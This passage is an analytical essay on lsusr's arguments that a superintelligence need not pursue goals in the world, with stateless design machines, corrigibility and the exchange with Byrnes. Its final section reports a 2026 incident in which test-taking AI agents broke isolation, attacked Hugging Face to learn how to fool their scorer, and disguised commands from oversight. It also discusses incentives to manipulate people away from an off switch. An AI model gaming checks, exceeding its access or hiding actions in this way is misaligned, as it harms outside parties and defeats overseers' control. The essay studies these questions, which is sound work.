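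The essay deserves that treatment as an argument about where we live, but it works much better as an ending to the dialogue, because it describes a failure that Timothy never considered. He asked whether the machine could find out what people want, but not what it might do to them to find out. He counted the deaths outside the machine but not the lives of the simulated people inside it. According to the essay, a simulated human is, from the inside, a human, but in 2021 lsusr told the simulated Elon Musk that he had no moral significance. The two claims can be reconciled, since GPT-3 was only producing Musk's lines and the machine in the story simulates whole people, but lsusr doesn't argue for either one.

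## Whether a superintelligence must pursue goals in the world

In "Human Values", Timothy assumes that solving AI alignment means building a superintelligent world optimizer with the right goal. lsusr had rejected that assumption years earlier, in comments replying to other people on LessWrong around 2021.

### The argument lsusr calls shaky

lsusr's book review of *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian's popular account of machine learning and its failures, praises the book highly, although lsusr admits to opening it "with an ax to grind". When a reader asked why, lsusr replied in a comment that a four-step argument kept coming up in private conversations about AI safety, and that it shut down discussion and was hard to check against evidence.

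| Step | lsusr's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Machine learning is rapidly becoming more powerful and, on current trends, will soon outperform people | Accepts, with doubts about the route |
| 2. Machine learning is the same thing as artificial intelligence, which is the same thing as a world optimizer | Denies |
| 3. World optimizers can easily turn the universe into paperclips by accident | Accepts in theory, and warns that practice may differ |
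| 4. So machine learning must stop advancing until someone solves the abstract puzzle of alignment | Rejects as unsupported without step 2 |

lsusr doesn't attribute this argument to AI researchers in general, and even allows that it might be right. The irritation comes from having heard too many bad versions of it.

Step 2 is false as stated, because a spam filter uses machine learning but doesn't pursue any goal in the outside world. lsusr can also imagine superintelligent machines that aren't world optimizers, and suggests that a superintelligence might be easy to build and a world optimizer hard. But the case for a halt doesn't depend on step 2, only on the forecast that somebody will use machine learning to build a world optimizer before anybody knows how to align one. A harmless superintelligence wouldn't refute that forecast, because a single dangerous one would confirm it.

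The complaint about evidence is a fair criticism of step 2, because no experiment can refute a definition, and also of lsusr's reply, because what lsusr can imagine is no easier to test. Christian's book won lsusr over because most of its ideas had passed practical tests, and one of them is relevant to step 3. Researchers have built systems that play video games well by rewarding them only for novelty and ignoring the score. These systems avoid dying in the game because death sends them back to the start screen, which they have already seen. This is far from a machine that resists being switched off, but it shows on a small scale how self-preservation can follow from a goal that doesn't include it.

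lsusr had a separate reason for opposing a halt. The Bayeswatch stories of 2021 imagine governments cooperating to suppress the most powerful AI systems. In *Bayeswatch a retrospective* (2026), lsusr explains that AI in 2021 didn't yet seem close enough to the singularity, the point at which AI progress feeds on itself, for regulation to be worth its costs. The stories were meant to draw attention to those costs. This objection is about timing, so it can expire. lsusr now thinks AI has solidly passed the point where better AI produces better AI, and observes that the alignment community has come to favour a global cap on development, but stops short of endorsing one.

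### Machines without an outside world

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published *Consequentialism & corrigibility* by mid-December 2021. In a comment on it, lsusr describes what a superintelligence that isn't a world optimizer might be like. lsusr calls a system consequentialist if it optimizes for a future state of the world, and gives two ways for an intelligence to avoid this.

A superintelligence can be local, meaning that only things within some small distance ε of it, in space and time, affect what it does. lsusr's example is special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. A more everyday example is a row of dominoes, where each domino falls because its neighbour hits it, whatever stands at the end of the row.

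Or it can be stateless. The term comes from functional programming, a style in which programs consist of functions in the mathematical sense:

y = f(x)

The same input x always gives the same output y, and the function remembers nothing from one run to the next.

lsusr thinks stateless systems are the easiest to build and consequentialist ones the hardest, with local systems in between. A mathematical function works the same way everywhere. Physical parts are local because physics is local. A world optimizer has to act here and now for the sake of something distant and later, so an engineer has to get effectively non-local behaviour out of local parts. lsusr says this is possible but hard.

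That may be a good guide to what engineers can design by hand, but it is a weaker guide to machine learning, where developers choose a measure of success and let training find a system that scores well on it. Evolution similarly produced humans, who plan decades ahead, entirely out of local parts.

The ranking matters because of corrigibility. The *Book Review* calls it easy to achieve in machines with a constrained view of reality, but hard in an agent that optimizes the real world. In the comment, lsusr says that corrigibility is "almost the default" for intelligences that aren't consequentialist, especially stateless ones. A stateless intelligence has no external world to optimize, and lsusr insists that this holds even if it is neither stupid nor boxed in.

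lsusr's illustration is the machine in the first Bayeswatch story that turns the prices of components into a design. Suppose it has to choose between two spacecraft. One needs ten mirrors and two engines, and the other needs four mirrors and five engines. If a mirror costs $3 million and an engine $4 million, the totals are $38 million and $32 million, so the machine returns the second design. If mirrors fall to $1 million, the totals become $18 million and $24 million, and it returns the first. A world optimizer with orders to cut costs would have other options, such as taking over the mirror factory, and a reason to stop anyone who tried to switch it off first. To the design machine, a price is only a number in the input. If someone pulls the plug halfway through, no part of the calculation counts that as a loss.

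This is a real form of safety, but the design itself could still be dangerous. If the machine knows far more about spacecraft than the engineers do, they may build something whose effects they can't foresee. Training raises another difficulty. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that consequentialism is a property of the process that chooses. A programmer may choose code for its consequences even if the code only makes a robot wiggle its arm. Similarly, developers could train a stateless design machine by rewarding designs that make money once built. Training would then favour any feature that brought in money, including features that misled buyers.

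lsusr's argument also runs into trouble with chess. A function that takes a position and returns a move needs no memory of its own, yet it can win a forty-move game, because the board stores the results of its earlier moves. It is stateless and it steers towards checkmate. What keeps the design machine harmless is that people use it once, on a narrow question, and decide for themselves what to do with the answer. That is much closer to boxing than lsusr allows.

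Developers now do something similar with language models. Write c for the context, meaning the text that the model receives, a for the action it chooses and r for the result. When a model runs as an agent, a simple program adds each action and its result to the context:

a₁ = f(c₁)

c₂ = c₁ + a₁ + r₁

a₂ = f(c₂)

The function f is the same at every step, but c₂ contains the result of the first action. The combined system has a memory and an outside world to act on.

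In the *Retrospective*, lsusr still considers statelessness "a very good insight" and describes language models as "very much stateless and reliant on a context window to save state". That description is accurate, but it also explains why statelessness gives so little protection, because the context window saves state for a language model just as the board does for the chess function. The worry that passive tools will turn into agents is older than this exchange. The essayist Gwern's website lists a 2016 essay called "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" under its *'AI safety' tag*.

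### The exchange with Byrnes

Byrnes and lsusr agree about more than their exchange might suggest. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states, meaning the state of the world after a plan is complete, from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. His example is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and then a cent to swap back. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

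Byrnes suspects that an AI with preferences only about future states can't be corrigible, and lsusr agrees. They disagree about Byrnes's remedy, a paperclip maximizer that gives every plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and the other measures how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The machine combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

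lsusr objects that both ideas are statements about the future, so the machine is still consequentialist. If the part about human control has bugs, "and it will", the universe becomes paperclips. Suppose the machine scores plans out of ten and weights the two scores equally. A modest plan gets 4 for paperclips and 9 for control, an average of 6.5. A ruthless plan gets 10 and 2, an average of 6, and loses. If a bug raises the ruthless plan's control score from 2 to 4, its average becomes 7 and it wins. lsusr would rather have a machine with no means of interfering with its masters' intentions in the first place.

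Byrnes's reply, which also appears in *All of lsusr's Comments + Replies*, denies that remaining in control is purely about future states. A plan that took power away from people and returned it much later would fit the idea that humans will *eventually* be in control, but would fit badly with the idea that they will *remain* in control. A later commenter, apparently without meaning to, supported lsusr by arguing that the second idea is just a preference for human control at every future moment. That seems right in the ordinary sense of "future", but Byrnes's example still matters because the two wordings permit different plans. The dispute over the label doesn't address lsusr's worry about bugs, which Byrnes concedes is a very important potential problem.

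Another commenter pointed out a difficulty that even a bug-free version might have. An AI could most prefer that nobody press the off switch but, once someone has pressed it, prefer switching off to staying on. It would obey the switch, but it would also have a reason to manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. People want the AI to switch off *if* they try to make it, and that condition involves cause and effect, including in cases that never happen. Byrnes answered that his proposal would rely on a concept involving causality and counterfactuals. He didn't offer a formal version, and he later became somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

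Byrnes's more important objection is that lsusr's machines wouldn't be powerful enough. He says somebody will build a dangerous consequentialist AGI sooner or later, so the world needs a safe AI that can also help with that problem, for example by having original ideas in alignment research or inventing powerful technologies. He thinks this takes means-end reasoning, in which the AI comes up with new intermediate goals and pursues them. He places himself between Yudkowsky, who expects powerful AIs to care only about future states, and lsusr, whose machines wouldn't care about future states at all.

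Byrnes is right about the first half of this, since a harmless machine is little protection against somebody else's dangerous one. The second half depends on the kind of work. A mathematician who proves a lemma on the way to a theorem is pursuing an intermediate goal, but that goal isn't to change the outside world. A machine could do a great deal of inventive work like that and only return text, so lsusr's 2026 observation that AI is solving long-standing mathematical problems doesn't settle the dispute. Testing a new technology is different, because somebody has to run the experiments, and developers have an obvious incentive to let the AI do it.

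### The agents of 2026

lsusr's reservations about step 1 have fared unevenly. The comment was "bearish" about the scaling hypothesis for existing architectures, which is roughly the idea that the same kinds of model will keep becoming more capable as developers add data and computing power. In the *Retrospective*, lsusr says that the most important thing the first Bayeswatch story got wrong was not knowing whether language models would level off below human intelligence. Most of the AIs in the stories aren't language models at all. lsusr now manages several AI agents that write all of lsusr's code, and colleagues put the gain in speed at somewhere between 10 and 1,000 times. (The range is wide enough to suggest that nobody measured it very carefully.)

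The doubt now looks too pessimistic, although new training methods and tools contributed to the progress along with scale. lsusr's distinction between how powerful a system is and how efficiently it learns from examples has held up better, since language models still learn from far more text than any person could read.

A stronger test of lsusr's position came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were taking a hacking test, and unintended faults in it made some of their tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

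The agents' reasoning is a good example of what Byrnes had in mind. They wanted to pass, and though they were supposed to obtain the answers by hacking, they had quickly found a way to work them out instead. But they believed the automatic scorer would read their records and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat.

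The agents also interfered with oversight. In roughly 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. lsusr had wanted machines with no means of interfering with their masters' intentions. Their tools gave these agents such means, and the isolation meant to contain them failed. lsusr accepts in the *Retrospective* that AI breaking containment is no longer science fiction. The *Book Review* came close to predicting the motive when it warned that a human, a cat or a machine will try to hack a system of rewards and punishments.

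The incident still differs from the paperclip machine because the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation gives no evidence that they wanted to change the world beyond it. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so other models may be less inclined to behave this way. The findings about motive are also less certain than the number of agents involved, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records.

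Examples of misbehaving agents, however many, cannot prove that a superintelligence *must* pursue goals in the world, and lsusr's design machine remains possible. The suggestion that world optimizers might be hard to build is weaker, at least for systems that pursue limited goals, because a language model can act on the world once it has tools and a place to store results. A developer could avoid this by letting the model only answer questions, but would then have to give up agents like the ones that write lsusr's code.
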